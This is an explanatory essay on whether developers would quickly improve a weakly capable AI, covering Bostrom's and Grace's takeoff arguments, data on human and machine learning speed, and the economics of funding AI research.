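# How quickly developers would improve a weakly capable AI, and whether human learning speed sets the pace

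## The argument that developers would quickly improve a weak AI

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers built systems that each did one kind of task. They have long wondered what would happen after someone built a system that could attempt almost any mental task but did most of them badly. A common answer is that it would improve quickly, because its promise would attract money, computing power and researchers, and because it would not need the twenty years a person takes to grow up. This account differs from the better-known idea of an AI that redesigns itself, because here people make the improvements.

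### How developers train and test a system

Developers make nearly all of today's general-purpose systems by machine learning. They write a program that contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, rather than writing out rules for a task such as translation. They then train the program by showing it examples and running a procedure that shifts the numbers a little after each batch, so that its output comes closer to the right answer. The result is called a model. Training a large model is slow and expensive, but copying one only requires copying a file of numbers.

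*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), attributes the field's long-run gains to more compute, more data and better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute and data. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and developers often count it in arithmetic operations. An algorithm is any step-by-step procedure for a computer. In machine learning, the word covers both the model's design and the method for adjusting its numbers. A developer who wants a stronger model can work on any of the three, and money helps with all of them, though not equally.

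Developers use benchmarks to check whether a new model is better than the last. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and people can take it too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, points out that scores can mislead because test questions leak into training data and developers tune their models to the tests that get attention. Models also tend to reach the top of a leading benchmark within about two years of its release, after which it can no longer show which model is better.

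### What counts as weak

A weakly capable AI here means a system that can attempt a wide range of tasks but does them worse than most people. On most tasks it performs near the bottom of the human range, which runs from an untrained beginner to the best human expert. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a reasonable example. Shah and colleagues credit it with basic abilities including translation, question answering and simple arithmetic.

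The definition is loose because machines have uneven skills. Members of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, who discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* online in 2014, met the same problem with the phrase "human-level". If a human-level machine must match people at every mental skill, it will be far better than people at many of them by the time it qualifies. If it only has to compete with people overall, it may combine superhuman talents with large gaps. Comparing prices doesn't help either, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that measure a microscope is superhuman. "Weak" therefore has to mean weak at most tasks, so a system could multiply faster than any accountant and still be weak.

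### The argument in five premises

Set out in order, the argument is this:

1. A weakly capable AI is evidence that its general approach works.
2. A better version would be worth much more than the present one.
3. Money, compute and staff therefore move towards the approach. (Call this the resource response.)
4. These resources raise the system's capability.
5. All of this is fast by the standard of human learning, in which a newborn takes about two decades to become a skilled adult.

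If all five hold, the system does not stay weak for long. The AI only has to look promising to people who can fund its development, and does not have to contribute to its own improvement.

Shah and colleagues give a recent version of the argument's middle steps. They think developers' willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on training will depend largely on whether intermediate models keep showing gains that could lead to economic value. They also note that wages and other pay for labour make up more than half of the world's output, so the potential gain from automating that labour is enormous. This is good support for the claim that a very capable system would be worth a great deal, but weaker support for the claim that a better version of a bad system would be, since a model that fails at a job slightly less often may still be useless for it.

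The conclusion covers only improvement through the human range and does not address whether progress would stop at the level of the best experts. Shah and colleagues looked for a principled reason why it would stop there and found none, though they concede that an unsuccessful search is somewhat anecdotal evidence.

"Fast" also needs defining, because writers on AI use the word for very different speeds. They call the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it a takeoff. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, as Sarma and colleagues report, measures takeoff by economic growth instead. In his "slow" takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one, which would still be far faster than any growth in economic history. The argument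 about weak AI requires much less speed than Bostrom's fast takeoff, because developers who took eight years to bring a poor system up to expert level would still have needed far less time than it takes to raise a human.

### Turing, Good and Bostrom's two reasons

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave an early description of how developers might improve a weak machine in a paper on whether machines can think (Turing 1950). He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and that at this rate sixty people might program an adult mind directly in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another design. Turing compared this process to evolution but hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter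 who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

Teaching any one machine and searching for a better design take separate amounts of time. Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching a machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He expected the gain in speed to come from the search. But if every design needed a full childhood before anyone could judge it, the search would be slow too, so the argument depends more on the premise about human learning speed than its place at the end of the list suggests.

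In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good shifted attention to machines that design machines. He expected that once an ultraintelligent machine existed, one far beyond any person in intellectual work, such machines would design all the later ones. He also devoted a section to the value of ultraintelligent machines. Bostrom later used both ideas.

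Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued that superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, would soon follow human-level AI. He gave two main reasons, which people often conflate. The first is that AIs would help build better AIs, which would in turn help build still better ones. The second is that each further improvement would become much more valuable around human level, so funding would increase.

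The funding reason would hold even for a system that could not write code, so conclusive evidence that AI systems do not help AI researchers would rule out the feedback loop but leave the funding reason intact. Bostrom added two supporting points that also do not depend on help from the AI. If chips keep doubling in speed every eighteen months, the same program will run twice as fast after eighteen months. And once one AI has mastered a skill, developers can load that skill into others without repeating the training, whereas every child has to be taught from the beginning. This removes much of the force of Turing's assumption about schooling.

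The 1998 paper gives the funding reason in a single sentence, without figures, but contains evidence for and against it elsewhere. In support, Bostrom quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on why AI stagnated for decades. In the mid-1960s researchers used ten-million-dollar supercomputers; by the 1990s many of them worked on personal computers costing a few thousand. Budgets shrank as fast as computing became cheaper, so the machines behind leading AI systems stayed at about a million instructions per second. When the available power finally rose in the 1990s, Moravec says, programs began to read text and recognise speech. If he is right, a lack of resources held the field back, which at least indirectly supports the idea that more resources would help.

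Against this, Bostrom concluded that even massive extra funding would buy only a very modest increase in computing power in the short term. He observed that the US government had ordered a computer twice as fast as the best then in existence, at a price of $94 million. Even if investors decide within a week to fund more chip production, new factories take longer to build.

Bostrom's 1998 claim also falls short of what the argument about weak AI requires, because he placed the sharp rise in value at human level, and a weakly capable AI is below that. He did expect steady pressure to improve weaker systems, since he believed that every step along the way carried large economic payoffs and that there was no natural place to stop. But steady pressure is less than a surge, so anyone who applies his reasoning to a weak system has to show that the surge would come before human level.

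### Effort divided by difficulty

In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom put the argument into a formula. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for the same reading group, summarises the relevant chapter and gives it as:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improvement

Bostrom calls the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance", meaning how much effort each further gain in capability takes. He also applies the formula to other kinds of intelligence. Organisations, for example, have high recalcitrance. People everywhere work hard to make them run better, but the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year.

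In an invented example of how the formula behaves, a weak system scores 40 on a capability scale and a human expert scores 90. At the start, developers put in 100 researcher-years of work a year, and each point of improvement takes 20 researcher-years. Then the system attracts attention, and the developers' effort rises tenfold.

| Situation | Effort per year | Cost of one point | Points gained per year | Years from 40 to 90 |
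|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 100 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Surge, difficulty level | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 1 |
| Surge, difficulty up fivefold | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Surge, difficulty up tenfold | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 10 |

In the last row the surge has disappeared from view. Developers are doing ten times the work for the same pace as before.

Difficulty is more likely to increase gradually than to jump at the start. Suppose the effort needed to gain a point doubles with every ten points gained. The whole climb then takes 6,200 researcher-years, or a little over six years at the higher level of effort. The last ten points alone take more than three of those years, so progress ends up slower than it was before the surge. Without the extra effort, the same climb would have taken 62 years, although an observer looking only at the curve might conclude that the effort had achieved nothing.

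Bostrom thought effort would rise because a machine's new abilities would attract interest and investment. He also thought difficulty might be low, mostly because there might be unused compute, data or known methods that could raise capability at once. A project might buy more hardware, an AI might read the whole internet, or a single missing insight might be enough to make the existing parts work together. The obvious objection is that developers would have used up most of these resources while building a system that worked at all.

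### Grace's reconstruction

Grace did not find the chapter's case convincing, and to make sure she was being fair to it she wrote it out step by step, adding assumptions where the reasoning seemed to rely on them. One term needs explaining first. "Crossover" is the point after which most of a system's further improvement comes from its own work and no longer from other people's work on it. In slightly simplified form her steps are:

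1. Growth in intelligence equals effort divided by difficulty, by definition.
2. When AI reaches human level, difficulty probably falls or stays level.
3. Effort rises after that point.
4. The ratio of effort to difficulty stays high for some time before crossover.
5. Either this high ratio produces explosive growth by itself, or crossover is close.
6. So human-level AI reaches crossover within minutes to years.
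7. After crossover, effort climbs ever faster as the AI becomes more able.
8. Difficulty does not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
9. So an AI at crossover becomes superintelligent within minutes to years.
10. So human-level AI probably becomes superintelligent within minutes to years.

Grace thought step 5 the most controversial. It offers two ways to get rapid growth, and she saw reason to doubt that crossover is near. She gave the example of Google's engineers making search 10 per cent faster to use. Google's staff use search too, but perhaps for only a couple of minutes a day, about half a per cent of their working time, so the improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of their time and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that small takes a very long time to have much effect. For crossover, a project's products would have to supply most of what the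 project itself uses, which she found hard to picture for Google and harder for most other projects.

If crossover is far off, the developers' own effort has to produce the explosive growth. A commenter on Grace's post accepted that interest in a promising AI would bring more effort, but objected that projects often attract more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need. Grace had briefly looked at renewable energy and seen surprisingly little relation between surges of funding and the pace of progress. The commenter also complained that the chapter didn't indicate how much effort would grow or where crossover might be. Without such estimates, the same reasoning would apply to almost any technology that people get excited about.

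I think this objection seriously weakens Bostrom's conclusion that takeoff would last a few years at most and end in superintelligence. It weakens the narrower claim about weak AI less, because that claim doesn't depend on steps 7 to 10 or require explosive growth. But the lack of numbers is a problem for both claims. In the table above, a tenfold rise in effort could mean one year or ten, and the formula doesn't determine which, because it is true by definition whatever the difficulty turns out to be.

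## How fast people learn, and whether machines are held to that pace

The fifth premise of the argument compares developers' progress with the two decades a newborn takes to become a skilled adult. The comparison would prove nothing if the causes of slow human learning also slowed machines, so it matters why people take that long.

### Why a person takes so long

A person has one body and one stream of attention, so they get at most one hour of experience per hour, and they sleep for about a third of that time. People also take in information slowly. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on human limits that designers might build into machines, lists several bottlenecks. For example, people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and the brain takes up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image.

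In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that people process about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. They used published results on activities such as typing, reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. Scientific American gives the range of the measurements as roughly 5 to 20 bits a second. The senses take in about a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister calculated that figure by multiplying the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye by about 270 bits a second each, as *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* explains.

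The lower number counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) points out. Which key a typist presses counts as information, but small differences in how the finger travels do not. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they believe carries most of a person's information. Their objection matters more for surgery or tennis than for law or accounting, which people learn mostly through words and deliberate thought.

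At 10 bits a second, someone awake for 16 hours handles about 72 kilobytes a day, or half a gigabyte by age twenty. Zheng and Meister worked out that everything a person learns in a lifetime would fit on a small thumb drive. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that someone who reads two books a week for seventy years finishes 7,280.

Human training also has to be repeated for every person. A surgeon who qualifies at thirty and retires at sixty-five can use the skill for thirty-five years, and then the hospital has to train a replacement from the beginning. Developers avoid this repetition by copying a trained machine, as Bostrom pointed out, though copying doesn't make the first machine learn any faster.

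### Practice, one question at a time

If some people learned many times faster than others, "human speed" would be a poor yardstick. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues looked for such differences in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023). They used 1.3 million observations from 27 datasets on students practising mathematics, science and languages online, from primary school to university. The software gave students feedback on errors, and the researchers estimated how much each practice attempt at a skill raised the chance of a correct answer.

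Students began practice at about 65 per cent correct, after any initial lectures or reading. The lower half started at around 55 per cent and the upper half at 75. But nearly everyone then improved at a similar pace, by about 2.5 percentage points per practice question. This is a gain of 0.1 in log odds in the researchers' model, where log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At that rate, a student who starts at 65 per cent needs about eight questions to reach 80.

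*Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, by Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, reports the same pattern in 821,890 observations from over 15,000 students across six school geometry topics. The three researchers work for the company that sells the tutoring software, and they warn that the statistical model is very new. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a similar result from 612,000 student interactions with a college chemistry course.

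Whether students' learning rates are "similar" is debatable, though. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, used Koedinger and colleagues' own figures to show that a student at the 75th percentile improves 1.5 to 2 times as fast per question as one at the 25th. He also objected that the model leaves out some learning. A student who starts at 75 per cent needs three or four questions to reach 80, while a student who starts at 55 needs thirteen, yet the model gives both about the same learning rate. Koedinger and colleagues attribute the gap at the start to earlier knowledge. Skycak thinks some of it is learning too, because some students get far more out of the explanation that comes before the questions. The estimated spread in learning rates can also more than double depending on how much of each student's practice analysts include in the model.

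Skycak supports his view with the example of a pupil he tutored, who got the top mark of 5 on a calculus exam after about 400 problems and weekly chats. The five pupils in his accelerated class each worked through about 4,000 questions and averaged 3.6. This is an anecdote about six children, but it suggests that the amount of practice people need to learn the same skill can differ by a factor of ten.

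Even a factor of ten is small compared with the differences between people and machines. Whoever is right about the students, practice works in small steps, so a learner's pace depends on both how much they learn from each step and how many steps they can complete in a day. A diligent student might answer a hundred questions in a day, while a computer can get through millions.

More practice does not help indefinitely. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, a study of Chinese classrooms, pupils got a given pitch right 65.6 per cent of the time on the first attempt, 70.4 per cent on the fifth and 72.7 per cent on the thirtieth. Most of the gain came in the first ten attempts. Some of the later gain may not reflect improvement, because the pupils who keep practising may be the better ones.

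Practice also has to come with feedback. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* reviews research on expertise and contrasts weather forecasters with intelligence analysts. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, while analysts face a new problem each time and may never find out. In jobs like the analysts', experienced people are often little better than beginners. Consistent with this, a meta-analysis of 88 studies of deliberate practice by Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) found that differences in practice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in performance at games and about a fifth in music and sport, but 5 per cent or less in education and the professions. Practice contributed more in more predictable activities. A machine, however fast it runs, also can't learn from an attempt if it gets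 no sign of whether its answer was right.

### Data needed and days needed

Two quantities that people often run together are sample efficiency and calendar speed. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Calendar speed is how much it gains in a given number of days. One formula connects them:

days to learn a skill = experience required / experience gathered per day

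A machine can be much worse than a person on the top line and still finish sooner if it is better on the bottom line by a larger factor.

People learn to drive with far less practice than machines need. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, notes that a teenager learns in under a hundred hours. Waymo's driverless cars had by then driven for millions of hours and were still working up to motorways and snow. But a company can run many cars at once. A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day gather a million hours of experience in a hundred days, which is less time than many teenagers take to get a licence.

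The gap is larger for language. A child who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by the age of twenty. According to the same essay, developers train leading language models on tens of trillions of tokens, each a word or part of one. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens processes, within months, well over 100,000 times as many words as the twenty-year-old has heard. The reader who finished 7,280 books, at 80,000 words each, would need about 34,000 lifetimes to read that much.

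Counting only words understates how much data children get, because they also learn by looking. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* puts the flow from the eye to the brain at roughly 10 million bits a second. Over twenty years of waking life, that adds up to about 500 terabytes, several times the size of the model's 20 trillion tokens. But blind children get none of this visual data and still learn to speak and reason, so it can't be what lets humans learn language from so few words.

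Evolution may explain the rest. The 2025 essay notes that the human genome holds a few billion bits, and guesses that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of choices that natural selection has tested. Its author thinks present methods for training models are crude by comparison. A few billion bits is less than a gigabyte, which leaves little room for facts about the world, so much of what a child inherits may be a good way of learning. If so, developers might find such a method too, and their systems would then need far less data, though nobody knows how hard it would be to find.

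Models can also learn something new from a few examples in a prompt, without further training. The essay's author doubted that this was real learning, since models struggled with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from two or three coloured grids. Newer models solve most of the first version of the test, so that evidence is out of date. Their success shows that after extensive training a machine can work out some unfamiliar rules from a handful of examples, but it doesn't show that machines can learn from scratch on little data.

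Game-playing systems give the cleanest comparison because a computer can run a game far faster than people can play it. The figures below for AlphaZero and AlphaStar come from their developer, DeepMind, and those for OpenAI Five come from its developer, OpenAI.

| System and game | Practice | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games, or about 5,000 years of non-stop play at an hour a game | 9 hours |
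| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | up to 200 years of play per version | 14 days |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | about 45,000 years of play | 10 months |

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five learned very quickly, even though they needed far more practice than people do. A human professional who plays fifty hours a week for twenty years gets about six years of non-stop play. After learning from recordings of human games, each version of AlphaStar got up to thirty times that much play in two weeks. OpenAI Five got more than 7,000 times as much as the professional.

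### Twenty years of experience in two

A general system might need something closer to a whole upbringing. Suppose it needs twenty years of experience and its developers complete the training in two. It has then learned at ten times human speed:

20 years of experience / 2 years of training = 10

Two years is not an arbitrary choice. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and that the computing a given sum buys doubles every eighteen months. Buying the computer early leaves more time to use it, but the computer is worse. If the developer buys it t years before the deadline, the total computing done is proportional to t × 2^(−t/1.5), which is highest when t is about 2.2. A developer who bought the computer ten years before the deadline would get only about an eighth as much done. So if compute is what holds a project back, its developers have good reason to wait and then train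 quickly, and a system that needs twenty years of experience will probably run well above human speed from the start. (Twenty years is also too high an estimate, since a twenty-year-old has slept through a third of them and spent many more hours on nothing very instructive.)

The calculation assumes that the experience can speed up along with the computer. That is true of text and simulated games, but not of conversations with real people or a robot's practice at folding shirts.

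Developers could instead run many copies at human speed. A hundred copies gather a hundred years of experience in one year. For some material, this is nearly the same as learning a hundred times as fast. One copy can study French law while another studies organic chemistry, because neither needs the other's results. Extra copies help less when one subject builds on another, as calculus builds on algebra, because a hundred copies that all spend a year on algebra have still not started calculus.

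How much the copies help depends on how much of the learning has to happen in order. If half of a twenty-year education has to happen in order, that half still takes ten years. A hundred copies can finish the other half in a tenth of a year, so the total is 10.1 years and the speed-up is about two. If only a tenth has to happen in order, the total is about 2.2 years and the speed-up is about nine. The speed-up reaches a hundred only if no lesson depends on any other. Making each copy ten times faster shortens every part of the education, including the parts that have to happen in order.

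AlphaZero's training combined parallel play with fast sequential learning. DeepMind ran games on thousands of chips at once and used them to adjust a single network 700,000 times in sequence over nine hours, or about 22 times a second. The parallel games provided more data for each adjustment, but the system could build on its discoveries within hours because the adjustments followed each other so quickly.

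Even these sums hold only if what the copies learn can be combined, which is easy when they all play the same game and train the same network. The 2025 essay considers a harder case, where developers apprentice copies to every profession and then try to merge them. The accountant's network and the therapist's network will have changed in different ways, so merging them may damage both. The accountant copy will also have learned confidential details about clients, which the developers would have to remove. Copying one trained system is therefore a much surer advantage than pooling what many separate copies have learned.

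### Would the first human-level AI be slow?

In 2014 a post on the forum LessWrong, *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, argued that early AIs would not think fast. Its main evidence was a simulation in which one of the world's largest computers took 40 minutes to reproduce one second of brain activity. At that speed, 2,400 times slower than real time, twenty years of experience would take 48,000 years.

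One commenter pointed out that the simulation had covered only 1 per cent of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, so a simulation of all of it on the same computer would run about 240,000 times too slowly. The commenter expected computers to become a thousand times more powerful in 17 years, which would cut the time needed to simulate one second of the whole neocortex to four minutes. Another 17 years at that pace would make the simulation faster than real time. The post's author answered that this assumed the trend in chips would continue for almost as long as it had already lasted. He also noted that recent gains had come from adding processors rather than making each one faster. Others replied that the brain does many things at once, so more processors were just what a simulation would need.

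A stronger reply rejected the comparison because simulating a thing in physical detail takes far more computing power than doing what the thing does. Modelling every electron in a pocket calculator's chip would take a huge computer, but any cheap phone can add. The post's author called this a bold claim, because nobody understood the brain's methods well enough to say how much computing power a computer would need to run them. He had a point at the time. Estimates of how much computing a brain does varied widely then and still do. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* cites a range of 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second, and *Artificial Stupidity* cites Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17. A single modern AI chip manages around 10^15 simple operations a second, so depending on the estimate, matching a brain could take anywhere from one chip to a hundred.

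Developers built the first general AI systems without simulating brains, and those systems were weak but not slow. GPT-3 made elementary mistakes, but it wrote a paragraph in seconds. The 2014 prediction that early systems would not be very clever was correct, but the reasoning behind it was wrong.

Some of the disagreement was also over the term "human-level". One commenter said that thought at a fifth of human speed should not count, since nobody could hold a conversation with it. The post's author expected human-quality thought to appear first at a hundredth of human speed. Developers can often get better answers by letting a model work on a problem for longer, so a system might still first match experts on a particular hard task while taking longer than they do. But unlike a child, a system that starts out slow only because it needs a lot of computing power can speed up as its developers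 find more.

### Where the clock still sets the pace

Some experience can be gained only as fast as events happen in the world. One of the 2014 commenters said that a programmer can often see the effect of a change within minutes, but someone who altered a few letters of human DNA to raise intelligence would wait years for the child to grow up. Crops, clinical trials and bridges also take time to show whether an idea worked. A lab can run a thousand trials at once, but it must still wait for the result of one trial before starting another that depends on it.

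Long projects cause a similar problem in software. Developers train a model on practice tasks by letting it try, checking whether it succeeded and adjusting it. The 2025 essay estimates that each attempt yields roughly one bit of learning. This is fine when attempts take seconds or minutes. When each attempt is a month-long project, developers can run ten thousand at once and collect ten thousand bits, but they can act on what they learn only twelve times a year. A model that works faster than a person would finish each project sooner, unless the project involves waiting for customers or colleagues.

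Developers could split the project into short tasks and score each separately. The essay's author, a programmer, thinks this would lose much of what makes someone good at long projects. When he finishes one piece of a large program, he also understands the rest a little better, and after twenty such pieces he may change the whole plan. A model that handles one piece and then discards its memory would never learn enough to do that. If this is right, sample efficiency matters more as tasks get longer, because attempts become too slow and expensive for developers to make up for poor learning by running more of them.

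The third delay comes after release. A new employee is better in the sixth month than on the first day, because people keep learning while they work. The essay describes language models as frozen once training ends, so that they do all their work "in their first hour on the job". A model can keep notes and refer back to the current conversation, but the author doubts that this will be enough for large projects, since handling ever longer texts takes a lot of computation and models are poor at choosing which parts to keep.

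This is a serious weakness in a worker, but it slows the developers less. They can collect the failures of thousands of deployed copies, train a new version on them and replace every copy at once, so a mistake that one copy makes in March can be corrected in all of them by summer. A frozen model still misses local knowledge that never reaches its developers but that an accountant picks up in a few weeks, such as how a particular firm keeps its books or which of two managers really approves the budget.

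## When improving a weak system pays

Training a new version on the failures of thousands of deployed copies costs money, and developers will continue only if someone expects to recover it. Two premises of the argument depend on that expectation. The first is that a better version would be worth much more than the present one, and the second is that resources therefore move towards it.

### The investor's sum

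A developer deciding whether to improve a weak system has to estimate four things, which fit together like this:

expected profit = chance of success × share kept × gain to users − cost of the project

Here the gain to users is the value they get from the better system over its useful life, minus the cost of the computers that run it. The share kept is the part of that gain the developer can turn into income.

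A hypothetical project costs $100 million, has a 30 per cent chance of success and would be worth $1 billion to users if it succeeded. If the developer keeps half the gain, the expected income is $150 million and the project is worth doing. If rivals copy the system within months and force the price down until the developer keeps only a fifth, the expected income is $60 million and the developer would expect to lose money, even though the system would be worth just as much to users.

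Developers usually keep very little of the value they create. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2 per cent of the value of new technology between 1948 and 2001. So the enormous value of automating human labour, which Shah and colleagues pointed to, doesn't determine how much anyone will pay to achieve it.

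Copying can also encourage improvement. A developer that already sells a system risks losing those sales when rivals catch up, so to keep its customers, it may pay for improvements that bring in no new income.

### Smooth value and thresholds

How the gain to users grows with capability matters as much as its eventual size. For example, an office job such as handling an insurance claim might have twenty steps, and a system might get each step right with the same probability. An employee could work alongside the system and keep whatever it gets right, saving $2.50 per correct step. Or the firm could let the system do the whole job unsupervised, which saves $50 if every step is right and costs $100 to repair if any step is wrong. A firm that would lose money this way doesn't use the system.

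| Steps right | Whole jobs right | Value per job, with an employee | Value per job, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | $40 | $0 |
| 90% | 12% | $45 | $0 |
| 95% | 36% | $47.50 | $0 |
| 98% | 67% | $49 | about $0 |
| 99% | 82% | $49.50 | $23 |
| 99.9% | 98% | $49.95 | $47 |

When an employee supervises the system, its value rises smoothly with the share of steps it gets right, and even a poor system earns something. The developer can use income from each improvement to help pay for the next. Without supervision, the system is worthless until it gets about 98 per cent of steps right, and then a single percentage point is worth $23 a job. A developer who raised that share from 80 to 95 per cent would have a much better system but still nothing to sell to firms that want to use it unsupervised.

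The threshold can be lower in real jobs, where a system may notice some of its own mistakes or checking may be cheap. Shorter jobs also have lower thresholds. With three steps instead of twenty, and the same savings and repair costs, the system starts to pay at about 87 per cent. A general system can attempt thousands of jobs. Even if each job has a sharp threshold, total income could rise fairly smoothly as the system improves, provided the thresholds lie at different levels.

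### Do investors wait for the payoff?

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a 2018 review by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, discusses two arguments for a late rush of money. The payoff-threshold argument is that steady technical progress can produce a sudden jump in value. For example, boats may improve a little every year, but they are no use for reaching the next island until one of them can make the trip. The human-competition argument is that AI may jump in value this way because people do most of the world's mental work. A machine slightly worse than people might have little to offer, while one slightly better could take over the job.

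AI Impacts considers both arguments weak. Workers differ widely in skill, so a machine will not become competitive with all of them at once, and how it compares with any one worker will vary by task. The group would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some important mental ability.

AI Impacts replies to the payoff-threshold argument with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Existing guns fire bullets at 100. Manufacturers who know about the threshold will put in effort until the faster gun costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Bullet speed may then jump, but value for money hardly changes, because buyers pay much more for the much better gun. AI Impacts admits that the argument is theoretical and that it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. Its one supporting case is nuclear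 weapons, which greatly increased explosive power per unit of weight without an obvious jump in cost-effectiveness.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) makes a similar argument about AI as a whole. It argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already be extremely valuable. People who build AI are trying to make it useful, so they are unlikely to overlook large, easy gains. Investors who foresee the payoff should therefore already be funding the weak systems that lead to it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's 2022 summary of the debate, gives the example of a company that improves its products for years without a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because its managers had neglected an obvious way to make money.

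Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much faster takeoff, objected in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but doubted that it would persuade a company's board to invest $100 million in scaling up. An early version, he argued, can contain most of the technology but have almost none of the impact. He said that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was not good enough to replace other methods, while AlphaFold 2 was. He added that a system may work and still earn nothing, as when regulators keep self-driving cars off the road.

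The two sides disagree partly about how far ahead investors can predict progress. Suppose a developer has reached 90 per cent on the twenty-step job and firms handle ten million such jobs a year. A system that reached 99 per cent would be worth about $227 million a year unsupervised. If the developer expects to keep half of that value for five years, success would bring in about $567 million. Investors who give the project a 30 per cent chance should be willing to spend up to $170 million on it, even though the present system earns nothing unsupervised. Those who give it a 5 per cent chance should spend no more than $28 million. So a long stretch without income deters investment mainly when investors doubt that the developers will eventually succeed.

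The arguments lead to different predictions about spending:

| Argument | While AI is weak | Around human level |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff thresholds | Low, because weak systems earn little | Jumps when systems become reliable enough for buyers |
| Human competition | Low, because people do the work better | Jumps as systems overtake typical workers |
| Anticipation | Already high, and rising with the prospects | Keeps rising, with no special jump |

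If Christiano is right, much of the extra investment arrives before a weak system looks impressive to outsiders. The developers' pace at that point already reflects the extra money, so a forecast that adds a further surge would count that money twice. If the threshold arguments are right, a weak system could go without money for years and then improve rapidly. Christiano was not certain of his view and, according to Astral Codex Ten, gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

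### How strongly research follows markets

Economists have tested whether researchers do more work on products that more people will buy. They usually report an elasticity, which is the percentage change in research output when the size of the market or the price changes by 1 per cent.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, studied how market size affects the introduction of new drugs in the United States. Because good drugs create their own markets, the economists used a change in demand that drug research had not caused, the ageing of the baby-boom generation. This enlarged the market for drugs that middle-aged people take and shrank the market for those that young people take. When the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1 per cent, companies introduced about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs of that type. Later work found a much weaker response. Dubois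 and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, estimated an elasticity of about 0.23, meaning that a 1 per cent larger market led to about 0.23 per cent more new drugs.

*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether higher energy prices led inventors to work on ways of saving or replacing energy. A 10 per cent rise in energy prices eventually produced about 3.5 per cent more energy patents, with more than half of the effect coming within five years. Popp also found that inventors responded more where they had useful earlier knowledge to build on.

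All three studies support the premise that researchers respond to expected gains, but their estimates of how much differ widely. If the expected market for a kind of AI doubled, research output would rise by 17 per cent using the elasticity from Dubois and colleagues and by 27 per cent using Popp's. It would rise sixteenfold using Acemoglu and Linn's drug result, if that result held for such a large change. The studies measure drugs and patents rather than spending. If each extra patent takes more effort than the last, spending may rise by more than the number of patents, but progress would not speed up to match.

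### When the money left

AI has also gone through long periods when it attracted little money despite its promise. Bostrom quotes Moravec's account of one such decline. Defence spending after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik had paid for the $10 million supercomputers of the 1960s, but funding fell after the Vietnam war, and by the late 1980s researchers were using $10,000 workstations. A group with one of the 1960s budgets could have bought a thousand of them.

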